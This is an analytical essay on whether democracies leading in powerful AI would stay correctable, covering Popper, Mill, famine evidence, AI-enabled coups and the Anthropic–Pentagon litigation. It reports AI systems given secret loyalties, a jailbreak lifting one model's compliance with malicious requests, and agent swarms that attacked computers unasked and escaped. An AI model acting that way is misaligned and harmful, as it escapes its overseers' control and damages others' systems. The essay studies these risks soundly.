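| They are seeking superintelligence | The state gathers scarce chips into one project, and leading researchers stop publishing. | Money and chips keep going mainly to ordinary uses. The government limits the training of the most powerful models. |

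Some of these signs would be hard to see. Those running a secret project would try to disguise it as ordinary commercial research, although diverting hundreds of thousands of chips from companies would probably delay their products. Other signs could have innocent explanations. For example, researchers might stop publishing because they feared competitors would steal their ideas, as many at American companies already have.

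Evidence about intentions can also go out of date quickly. A forecaster using Mao's record in 1975 would not have predicted Deng's reforms, and many foreign observers in 2012 wrongly expected Xi to be a reformer. Xi is 73, and if powerful AI takes ten years to arrive, the person who controls it in China may be someone whose views are unknown outside the Party.

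## Error correction as the claimed advantage of democracies

Nobody knows who will govern China or the United States when powerful AI arrives, and either country could have a leader with terrible ideas. Proponents of a democratic lead need a reason to prefer the American risk, and their strongest is the Asymmetry premise, that citizens of a democracy can still undo its mistakes, including grave ones. This premise does not assume that Americans have better values or wiser leaders.

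Aschenbrenner trusts democracy's ability to correct itself because he doesn't "know what the right values are", and in Situational Awareness he quotes the line "time has upset many fighting faiths". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote it in a 1919 dissent, when the US Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold long prison sentences for radicals who had handed out leaflets against sending American troops to Russia. The Court published his dissent, lawyers kept arguing about it, and in 1969 the Court adopted a rule at least as protective of speech as the one he had wanted.

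### Popper and Mill

The philosopher Karl Popper centred his theory of democracy on removing rulers in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He explained the theory again in *From the archives* (Popper, 1988), an essay for The Economist, because he thought readers had missed its point. Popper asked how to design a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, whereas thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. He thought the simplest way to make rulers removable was to let a majority vote dismiss the government.

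Popper doubted the goodness of democracy, so he based his case for it on the evil of dictatorship, which he considered certain. Even a kind dictator, he wrote, would rob everyone else of their responsibility. He did not think majorities were usually right. Voters may be unable to design a good policy, but people who have lived under a government have some basis for judging it.

By this standard, some democracies correct themselves better than others. Popper favoured two-party systems because he thought coalition governments blurred responsibility and let parties stay in office after losing votes. Project Syndicate's *Democracy Without Democrats* points out that his definition has a gap, because voters may remove the people who believe in democracy. Popper held that no majority, however large, should be able to abolish the rule that lets people dismiss a government, but such a rule needs people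 to defend it. In March 1933, after Hitler's government had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies, the Reichstag gave him the power to make laws. The vote met the two-thirds majority that the German constitution required.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) describes the error correction that has to happen between elections. Mill thought people held more sensible opinions than foolish ones only because they could correct their mistakes through experience and discussion of what it meant. He concluded that we can rely on human judgement only when the means of setting it right are "kept constantly at hand". In his view, we can reasonably believe something that critics have had every chance to refute, but if we forbid them to try, we assume that we cannot be wrong.

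Mill thought absolute rulers were especially prone to overconfidence in their own opinions because they were used to deference. His strongest example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered among the best men of his age but who persecuted Christians. Mill's argument therefore applies to good rulers as well as bad ones.

### Detecting, deciding and enforcing

To correct a mistake, a country has to detect it, decide to change course and enforce the decision. Journalists, opposition parties, researchers and victims detect mistakes. Voters, courts and legislatures decide whether to change course. Officials and soldiers have to obey the decision, even when it removes the person who has been giving them orders.

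American school desegregation shows how much error correction depends on enforcement. The Supreme Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954, after decades of lawsuits. Three years later, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in army paratroopers, who escorted the students to class. If the soldiers hadn't obeyed him, the ruling would have had little effect there.

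Gambian voters defeated Yahya Jammeh in December 2016, after he had ruled for 22 years, but enforcement within the country failed. Jammeh accepted the result and then changed his mind. He left in January 2017, after neighbouring countries had sent in troops. If one state dominated the world, it would have no neighbours able to intervene in this way.

Autocracies have their own ways of correcting mistakes, including internal reports, petitions and debates among senior officials. They are often good at enforcement, since a leader who changes his mind does not have to win a lawsuit or an election first. They are weakest when the mistake is the leader's own, because he can overrule anyone who dares to point it out.

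### What famines show

The best-known evidence that democracies correct mistakes better than authoritarian governments comes from famines. Amartya Sen (1999) argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He wrote that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, for example by giving paid work to people who can no longer afford food. A government that faces elections and a critical press has to make that effort. India suffered famines until the end of British rule, but Sen argued that they disappeared once it had elections and a free press.

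Sen's starkest contrast is with the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and collectivise its farms. By his figure, nearly 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961, while the government left its policies in place for three years. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, saw the problem and criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and ordered a purge of officials with similar views. Mao later conceded, in a passage quoted in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003), that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". But Peng's criticism had reached Mao and he had rejected it, so better information alone would not have been enough.

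The statistics mostly support Sen. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) lists three famines in democracies since 1860, excluding events that killed fewer than a thousand people. One struck an Alaskan island with little connection to the rest of the United States, and another struck southern Sudan during a civil war. The third was in the Indian state of Maharashtra, and scholars disagree about whether it raised the death rate. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025) compares famines with V-Dem's ratings of freedom of expression. Among the countries scholars have debated most, every famine in a place rated in the upper half of the scale killed fewer than 100,000 people, except in southern Sudan.

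Critics have found smaller exceptions. Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that the 1966–67 drought in Bihar, in democratic India, fits Sen's description of a famine. The state's registered death rate was 34 percent higher in 1967 than in 1968. In the worst areas, labourers ate about 1,200 calories a day, while farmers who worked their own land ate over 1,800. In *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, Rubin (2008) attributes a famine in a country with a free press and competing parties largely to the government's worsening relations with foreign donors.

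Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argue in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* that famine relief has to be paid for by people who are not starving. An elected government can therefore gain votes by neglecting a small starving group, while a dictator may feed a large one to stay in power. On this account, elections make a government responsive only to people whose support it needs.

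Democracies are also less good at correcting slow harms than sudden ones. The Los Angeles Times (1998) noted that China had raised life expectancy to nearly 70 before its market reforms of 1979, far outpacing India. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more deaths every eight years or so than China's great famine. Newspapers report sudden famines but rarely chronic hunger. Wealth also complicates the comparison, since most democracies are rich and people in rich countries seldom starve. That makes India, a poor democracy, the most useful case for Sen, and it has handled sudden disasters well but lasting ones badly.

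### How autocracies have corrected themselves

China's reforms are the strongest evidence that autocracies can correct very large mistakes. After 1978 the government let farming households work their own plots and sell part of what they grew, and grain output rose by about a third in six years. In 1981 the Party officially condemned the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of purges and mob violence.

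This correction took about 20 years from the start of the Great Leap Forward, and it needed several opportunities for change. Mao died in September 1976. Within weeks his colleagues arrested his widow and her closest allies, and by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping had outmanoeuvred Mao's chosen successor. Deng also visited Japan and Singapore that autumn and saw how far China had fallen behind. If the Permanence premise is true, powerful AI could remove all of these opportunities.

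The reformers also did not allow debate on some questions. Deng corrected the policies that had made China poor but kept the political system that had allowed one man to impose them. In 1979, Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had put up a poster in Beijing demanding democracy, received a 15-year prison sentence.

China ended its zero-Covid policy quickly in late 2022 once the leadership decided to, but the decision came late. In May 2022 the head of the World Health Organization had called the policy unsustainable, and censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. When the restrictions ended, only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, while one American research team estimated nearly 1.9 million excess deaths in two months. The pandemic as a whole does not clearly favor democracies,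 since more than a million Americans had already died of Covid and China's strict controls had saved many lives in 2020 and 2021.

Population policy offers a closer comparison. China limited most couples to one child from 1980 until the end of 2015, long after births had fallen below the level needed to replace the population. India also used coercion after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975, jailed opponents and censored the press. Over the next two years her government sterilised millions of people, many under pressure. Voters removed her in March 1977 and the campaign collapsed. They had that chance only because she called an election she had earlier postponed. She may have called it because censorship had hidden how unpopular she was.

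Sen argued that persuasion could lower birth rates as effectively as coercion. When he wrote, the Indian state of Kerala had a fertility rate of 1.7 children per woman, below China's 1.9. He credited high literacy, especially among women, and years of public debate about the effects of large families on young women. In his view, discussion informs a government of what people want and also changes what they want. This second effect is the kind of correction that matters most if today's values are wrong.

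### One mistake, two governments

Suppose two governments, only one of which can lose an election, receive identical, obedient AI systems. Both governments and most of their citizens believe that people with hereditary disabilities should not have children, so both governments order the AI to find such people and have them sterilised.

The two countries would do about the same harm at first. In the democracy, victims could sue, geneticists could publish evidence against the policy, and a small party could campaign against it. A court or a new parliament might then end the policy, though this could take decades because the voters share the mistake. In the autocracy, the victims would have to hope that the ruler changed his mind, his successor disagreed, or somebody overthrew him.

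Forced sterilisation offers a rough comparison of how democracies and dictatorships correct errors, without AI. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century. The Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927, in an opinion by Holmes, the judge whom Aschenbrenner quotes on fallibility. Most states had stopped by the 1970s, after scientists, courts and legislatures turned against it. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and went on to murder disabled people in large numbers. Its programme lasted only about a decade because foreign armies destroyed the regime.

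Suppose, for illustration, that a democracy has a 3 percent chance each year of ending the policy and an ordinary autocracy has a 1 percent chance. After fifty years, the chance that the policy has ended is about 78 percent in the democracy and 39 percent in the autocracy. If AI protects the ruler so well that the autocracy's yearly chance falls to 0.1 percent, its fifty-year chance drops to about 5 percent.

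An autocracy can also correct an error faster than a democracy. Both German states inherited a law against sex between men. West Germany kept the harsher Nazi version, its constitutional court upheld it in 1957, and its courts convicted about 50,000 men before parliament changed the law in 1969. East Germany, a one-party dictatorship, repealed its law in 1968. The ruling party could easily accept this reform because it did not threaten the party's hold on power. East Germans could not end the party's rule until 1989, when the Soviet Union declined to save it.

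### When uncertainty favours staying correctable

An open society can abandon a right value as well as correct a wrong one, so uncertainty about values does not automatically favour keeping them open to change. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, or at least one that people would accept after full discussion. Let *c* be the yearly chance that a society with the wrong answer corrects it, and *e* the yearly chance that a society with the right answer loses it. In the long run the society is right *c* / (*c* + *e*) of the time, which is 75 percent if *c* is 3 percent and *e* is 1 percent.

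A locked-in regime keeps its founders' answer forever. If *p* is the chance that the founders were right, an open society does better over the long run when *c* / (*c* + *e*) is greater than *p*. By this measure, someone completely sure of their values would have no reason to leave them open to change. Aschenbrenner's argument applies to people who doubt their own values, and Mill's remarks about confident rulers give founders a reason to doubt themselves more than they do.

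The calculation also shows that Mill needed to assume *c* is larger than *e*. If societies lost right answers as often as they found them, they would be right only half the time, however freely they argued. Mill's belief that wrong opinions gradually yield to fact and argument amounts to this assumption. The history of slavery gives him some support, since nearly every country has abolished it in law and few have brought it back. But autocracies abolished it too, and the Nazis came to power in a country with excellent universities and a free press.

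If a democracy with powerful AI also became impossible to correct, *c* and *e* would be zero in both countries, and the outcomes would differ only in the quality of the winner's values. If a democracy had a 60 percent chance of being right on a serious question and an autocracy had 40 percent, a democratic victory would be better. But it would still leave a 40 percent chance of a permanent mistake, and preventing anyone from locking in their values might be a better goal than winning. Many people would still choose American values over the Party's for good reasons, such as the freedom to criticise the government. But Aschenbrenner said that better values were not his only reason for wanting democracies to win. His stronger reason, that democracies can correct their mistakes, holds only if the press, the courts and soldiers' obedience to the law survive powerful AI. It also offers much less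 to foreigners, who cannot vote the winner out.

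## Whether democracies would stay correctable with powerful AI

The Permanence premise is a reason to doubt that citizens of a democracy could still overrule leaders who had powerful AI. If obedient machines let a dictator rule without soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, they would let an elected president do so too. Anyone who believes that AI could make a Chinese dictatorship permanent has to explain why an American leader couldn't also use it to stay in office permanently.

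Democracies still need soldiers to refuse some orders. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to have legislators dragged out of the chamber. The soldiers held back, and less than three hours after the declaration all 190 legislators present voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April.

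Democracy depended on soldiers obeying the president at Little Rock in 1957, and on soldiers disobeying the president in Seoul. An AI built to obey its commander would have acted rightly only at Little Rock. To act rightly in both cases, it would have to put the law above the person giving the orders, and someone would have to decide how it interpreted the law.

### How a small group could take over

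*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how advanced AI could let people seize power without the many helpers they have always needed. A head of government could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it worked normally for everyone until the person it was loyal to needed it. Or a few people could have sole use of the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy, because their company or agency had it before anyone else.

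Secret loyalties are especially hard to guard against because nobody can yet read a model's aims from its parameters. If AI systems build their successors, one with a secret loyalty could pass it on.

Davidson described three routes to power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Plotters could take over automated armed forces, a private group could build forces of its own, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Elected leaders have ended most of the democracies that failed after the Cold War, usually gradually, by packing courts and harassing the press. They needed judges, prosecutors and civil servants to go along. AI could replace some of those people and advise the leader on how to get round the rest.

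Davidson and his co-authors wanted developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups and to let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. They also wanted several independent bodies to have access to comparably capable AI.

On a more pessimistic view, superintelligence would end liberal democracy whoever built it. Suppose an American defence agency has the first such system, and the official in charge decides to keep the power it gives. The system would defeat any troops the president sent to the data centres, and the official would ignore any law Congress passed. Elections and newspapers would continue only as long as the official allowed them.

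Those who argue this way see two possible ways to avoid this outcome. AI could progress slowly, with control spread so widely that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or a superintelligence could protect democracy by refusing orders to abolish it. But it would have to refuse its own makers too, so if they had defined democracy badly, they might never be able to fix the mistake. They would also lock in today's form of government and rule out better ones that nobody has invented yet.

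The argument depends on the strong form of the Dominance premise, that one system could suddenly outmatch all the others. If progress were gradual, rival companies and allied governments could resist the official. A proponent of a democratic lead cannot consistently make this reply while also warning that a lead of a few months might let Beijing conquer the world. An advantage large enough to defeat the Chinese army could probably defeat the American army too.

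### Amodei's ranking and his limits

Amodei conceded much of this in January 2026, when he ranked democracies second and AI companies fourth among the threats. He wrote that democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but that AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round those safeguards. He compared democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but can also be attacked by. Companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but they control data centres and could use their products to brainwash millions of users.

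His list takes account of access to AI, initial political power and history of repression. The United States would come first on the first two alone, because it has the best AI and the strongest armed forces. China comes first mainly because of its history of repression.

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home but allow, with great care, autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy. He says existing law does not cover all the uses he would rule out. For example, an American government could probably record every conversation on the street without violating the constitution, and AI could now infer each citizen's loyalties from the recordings.

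The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* pointed out that the rule restrains governments only at home. Amodei approves of using the same tools against autocracies, including to disrupt them from the inside. The article also noted that Palantir, which supplies Claude to the government, works for the agency that tracks down migrants in the United States. A government that builds surveillance tools for use abroad could later use them at home.

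In June 2026 Amodei proposed four legal limits:

- Fully autonomous weapons would have to answer to courts, legislatures and senior human officers. A judge or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate authority.
- Nobody could use such weapons inside the United States, including the police.
- The government could no longer buy Americans' personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk, which current law allows.
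- Anyone facing action by the government, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own.

The first limit would make machines refuse the kind of orders that Korean soldiers refused. The last would prevent the government from having sole use of the best AI, at least in court. None of the four limits addresses secret loyalties. Amodei's separate proposal for compulsory testing of new models covers hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Testers wouldn't be looking for a hidden loyalty to a person, though a good test for loss of control might uncover one.

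As a check on companies, Amodei points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the firm to its mission. In September he added a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them to be there. He expected that evaluators a company admits voluntarily would end up applying for jobs there.

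### American democracy before powerful AI

Amodei wrote that safeguards were already eroding in some democracies, without saying which. V-Dem's researchers count the United States among them. In their 2026 report, which covers events through 2025, they moved it from liberal democracy, its category for more than fifty years, to electoral democracy. Its liberal democracy score fell by about a quarter in one year, mainly because Congress did less to constrain the president and civil liberties weakened. Its election ratings hardly changed.

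These scores depend on experts' judgements. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that experts might have become gloomier. When they used measures that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, they found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. V-Dem researchers replied that they saw little evidence of growing gloom among their experts, and that such measures miss leaders who weaken courts and the press but still hold elections. Little and Meng's data end before President Trump's second term, so they are a reason for caution about V-Dem's method but don't show what happened in 2025.

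Recent events in the United States, which can be judged without expert ratings, give mixed evidence. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate abuses inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. That September a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Supreme Court checked Trump more firmly on larger matters. In December 2025 it refused to let him deploy the National Guard around Chicago over Illinois's objections, and in February 2026 it struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency-powers law. He did not defy the Court, but turned to a different tariff law.

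Americans can therefore still remove their government in a free election, which is the minimum that the Asymmetry premise requires. But the checks that have to work between elections had already weakened before anyone had powerful AI.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tested Amodei's limits a month after he published them. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

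American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

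On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or use an emergency production law to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later remarked that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

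Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not to unelected technology executives. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

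Anthropic agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. Its lawyers argued that a government that disliked its terms could buy from someone else, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

The government's complaint about unelected executives deserves weight. A democracy in which companies decided which wars the army could fight would be badly run, and Amodei himself ranks AI companies as a threat. But Anthropic had no veto, and its only real power was to refuse to sell, as any supplier may. Judge Lin found that its limits were purely contractual, and that once the department had a model, the company could not see how anyone used it, change it or shut it down.

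Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. The table compares Judge Lin's order with the appeals court's ruling, as described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| Issue | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, Washington, 25 September 2026 (two votes to one) |
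|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the law in question | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might, even without hostile intent |
| Claude's refusal to answer some questions at a health agency | The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic quickly helped to fix the problem | Reasonable grounds to fear a refusal during an operation |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids | Because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy |
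| Procedural steps the department skipped | A real harm to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Result | A permanent injunction against the wider ban | The department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The dissenting appeals judge thought the second law also required malicious intent. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The same day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk and that the department was not using Claude for war, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

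### Which checks worked

The trial court worked best. In March, within weeks of the ban, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation before her, rejecting what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the law let the government label an American company a potential adversary for disagreeing with it. The government did not defy the order, and five months later she made the block permanent.

The appeals court deferred much more to the government. In April, while American forces were fighting Iran, it refused to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with the military in wartime. A president who wanted to escape judicial checks would have a reason to prolong a conflict.

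Officials did little to slow the ban on Claude. Some agencies began cutting it off on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several others followed within days. The reason given in one State Department message was "per POTUS", meaning the president. Officials could have refused or asked for legal advice first, but they carried out an order that a judge later found unlawful. In this case, AI officials trained to obey the president could hardly have been more compliant than the human ones were.

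Congress had a small part. Hegseth notified its committees, as the law required, but his letters left out what milder measures he had considered.

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some work but did not impose its limits on the government, because other suppliers were available. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban. It said it had secured its own protections, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. A company's refusal, like a soldier's, stops the government only if enough others also refuse.

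The appeals court's reasoning could also create a problem for Amodei's proposed laws. According to Mondaq, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even though the company could not alter the model after delivery. A developer that trained a military system to refuse unlawful orders would constrain operations in the same way. The department might call that developer a supply chain risk too, unless Congress had required the refusals.

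A proponent of a democratic lead can fairly compare all this with China. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the stock-market listing of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, and Ma disappeared from public view for months. Anthropic fought the president in court, won part of its case and listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock-market listing, though it says the ban has cost it billions in lost business.

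The comparison shows a large difference between the two countries today. It is weaker evidence about a future with powerful AI, because the American government obeyed Judge Lin when it still depended on people who expected it to obey.

### People without a vote in the winning country

Even a perfectly correctable democracy would answer only to its own voters. Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. In January 2026 he also raised what he called a stronger version of his position, in which autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution. His June plan is softer in tone and leaves members in charge of their own affairs, but the coalition would still contain and outcompete regimes that stayed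 repressive.

Whether this dominance would itself be a lock-in depends on who could end it. Voters inside the coalition could end it if their democracies survived, but people outside could not, for the same reason that nobody could overthrow a dominant China. V-Dem's researchers count nearly three-quarters of the world's people as living under autocracy, including those in India, which they class as an electoral autocracy. By that count, even a coalition of every democracy would give a vote to only about a quarter of humanity.

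British rule in India shows how democratic correction can fail people who have no vote. Britain had free elections and a critical press in 1943, when a famine in Bengal killed between two and three million people. The war cabinet in London, which did not answer to Bengali voters, repeatedly turned down requests to ship enough food. India became independent four years later because British voters had elected a Labour government, Indians had resisted British rule for decades, and the Second World War had exhausted Britain. Of these three causes, only a change of mind among voters would still be possible under a coalition with overwhelming AI.

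Voters in a dominant democracy sometimes change their minds about an empire. The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898. In 1934 Congress promised the islands independence, which they gained in 1946, even though they could not have forced the United States to leave. Self-interest played a part, as some of the support came from American farmers who wanted to keep out Philippine sugar.

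A milder kind of dominance might be easier to defend. The coalition could enforce one rule, that every people must be able to remove its rulers, and leave each country to decide everything else. Popper wanted no majority to be able to overturn that rule. Enforcing it would still be a lock-in, but it would keep nearly every other question open, including for people who now have no say.

Deciding who has broken the rule is difficult. V-Dem's classification of India is controversial, and a coalition that wanted India's help against China would have good reason to overlook doubts about its democracy. A dominant member could also decide that its own elections met the standard when they didn't. If the United States led the coalition and stopped holding free elections, its allies would have to contain the country whose AI protected them.

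### Whether democracies keep an advantage

Proponents of a democratic lead can accept much of this and still prefer that democracies win. A democracy has more people who can block a bad decision. The American president shares power with Congress and the courts, and the fifty states have their own police and laws. Allies can also act as a check. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips. A president who seized power would need both countries' cooperation, at least until American factories could replace theirs.

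These obstacles work only if the people behind them keep some power of their own. A state governor whose police rely on federal AI can do little to resist the federal government. So access to good AI for courts, legislatures and states may matter as much as legal limits on the president.

A democracy also has a better starting position, since an autocracy with powerful AI would begin with an irremovable ruler. But a democracy could still lose its freedom, and if the Permanence premise is true, it would never get it back. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance each year of falling to a leader who then makes himself irremovable. Its chance of still being free is about 60 percent after 50 years and about 13 percent after 200. That is much better than starting as a locked-in dictatorship, but at that rate the advantage shrinks toward zero.

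If a democracy's risk of falling were 1 percent a year and good laws immediately began halving it every ten years, the democracy would have about an 86 percent chance of never falling. If the halving began 20 years later, the chance would be about 70 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why advocates want a lead that leaves time to legislate before AI becomes powerful enough to protect a usurper.

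American legislators have responded to abuses by security agencies before, though slowly. From 1956 the FBI ran a secret programme to disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations. The public learned of it in 1971, after activists broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent the files to newspapers. A Senate committee investigated in 1975, and in 1978 Congress passed a law requiring warrants from a special court for spying on foreign agents inside the United States.

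That correction took 22 years from the start of the programme and depended on burglars whom the FBI never caught. Powerful AI would have made them much easier to find. Congress would also have to pass Amodei's four limits, and a president whose powers they would reduce would have to sign them, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto.

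## Whether the danger justifies racing for a lead

Proponents of a democratic lead expect it to provide time for good laws and careful engineering. The Means premise is that democracies can get ahead and that the risks of trying are worth taking. The greatest of those risks is that developers in a hurry build AI that nobody can control. Such AI could end human freedom as irreversibly as any dictator could, so a strategy against permanent tyranny has to account for both dangers.

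### A lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner expected developers to rush if they led a dictatorship by two months, but thought a two-year lead would let them slow down. He wrote in Situational Awareness that they could pause, or "cash in" part of the lead by moving a large share of their computing power from making AI more capable to learning how to control it.

Anthropic gives the same reason for wanting a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies on both sides would release models with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent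 for American models.

Those figures show how easily criminals could misuse the models, but they are weak evidence about who would keep control of a superintelligence. The most alarming incident of 2026 happened at an American company. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's.

A lead gives developers a chance to be careful, but they may not take it. American companies were about seven months ahead of China when OpenAI's agents escaped, and OpenAI paused its training only afterwards. American companies also race one another. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. If one is a month behind the other, both have a reason to hurry, even if China is two years behind.

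### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that opponents of American safety laws were "absolutely correct" to argue that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. He expected both countries to keep going unless they saw very strong evidence of danger, and by 12 September 2026 he thought he had seen such evidence.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

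His plan had three steps. Leading companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. With today's models, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

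According to Bauschard, Amodei says that under this plan democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the CCP, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. Amodei wants a year or two, but the lead is only about seven months, or perhaps nine if American companies' unreleased models count.

According to Kumari, Amodei thinks tighter chip controls, better security at AI companies and action against smuggling could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The swarm he fears could arrive within one year, in which case most of the extra lead would come too late.

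Two analyses from late 2026 suggest that slowing down would shrink the American lead less than Amodei assumes. A ChinaTalk article compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models, buy training materials cheaply a few months after American companies pay full price, and copy ideas that others have shown to work. Without this help, the article estimates, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow and would slow down too.

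The ChinaTalk article considers two ways of slowing AI development. Limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all. Holding finished models back longer before release would reduce the lead little, if at all, because Chinese developers would have to wait as well. But this delay would not slow the work inside the companies, which worries Amodei most.

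American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers get 90 to 99 percent less data when it hides its models' reasoning and blocks suspicious users, although it expects them to find ways around these defences. If such defences work, the lead should grow. But China would then depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

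In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's lead of a few months in models matters less than its advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American company that let China catch up could then pull ahead again. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else.

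Parrack also doubts that rushing saves time. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, China could erase the lead with a single theft.

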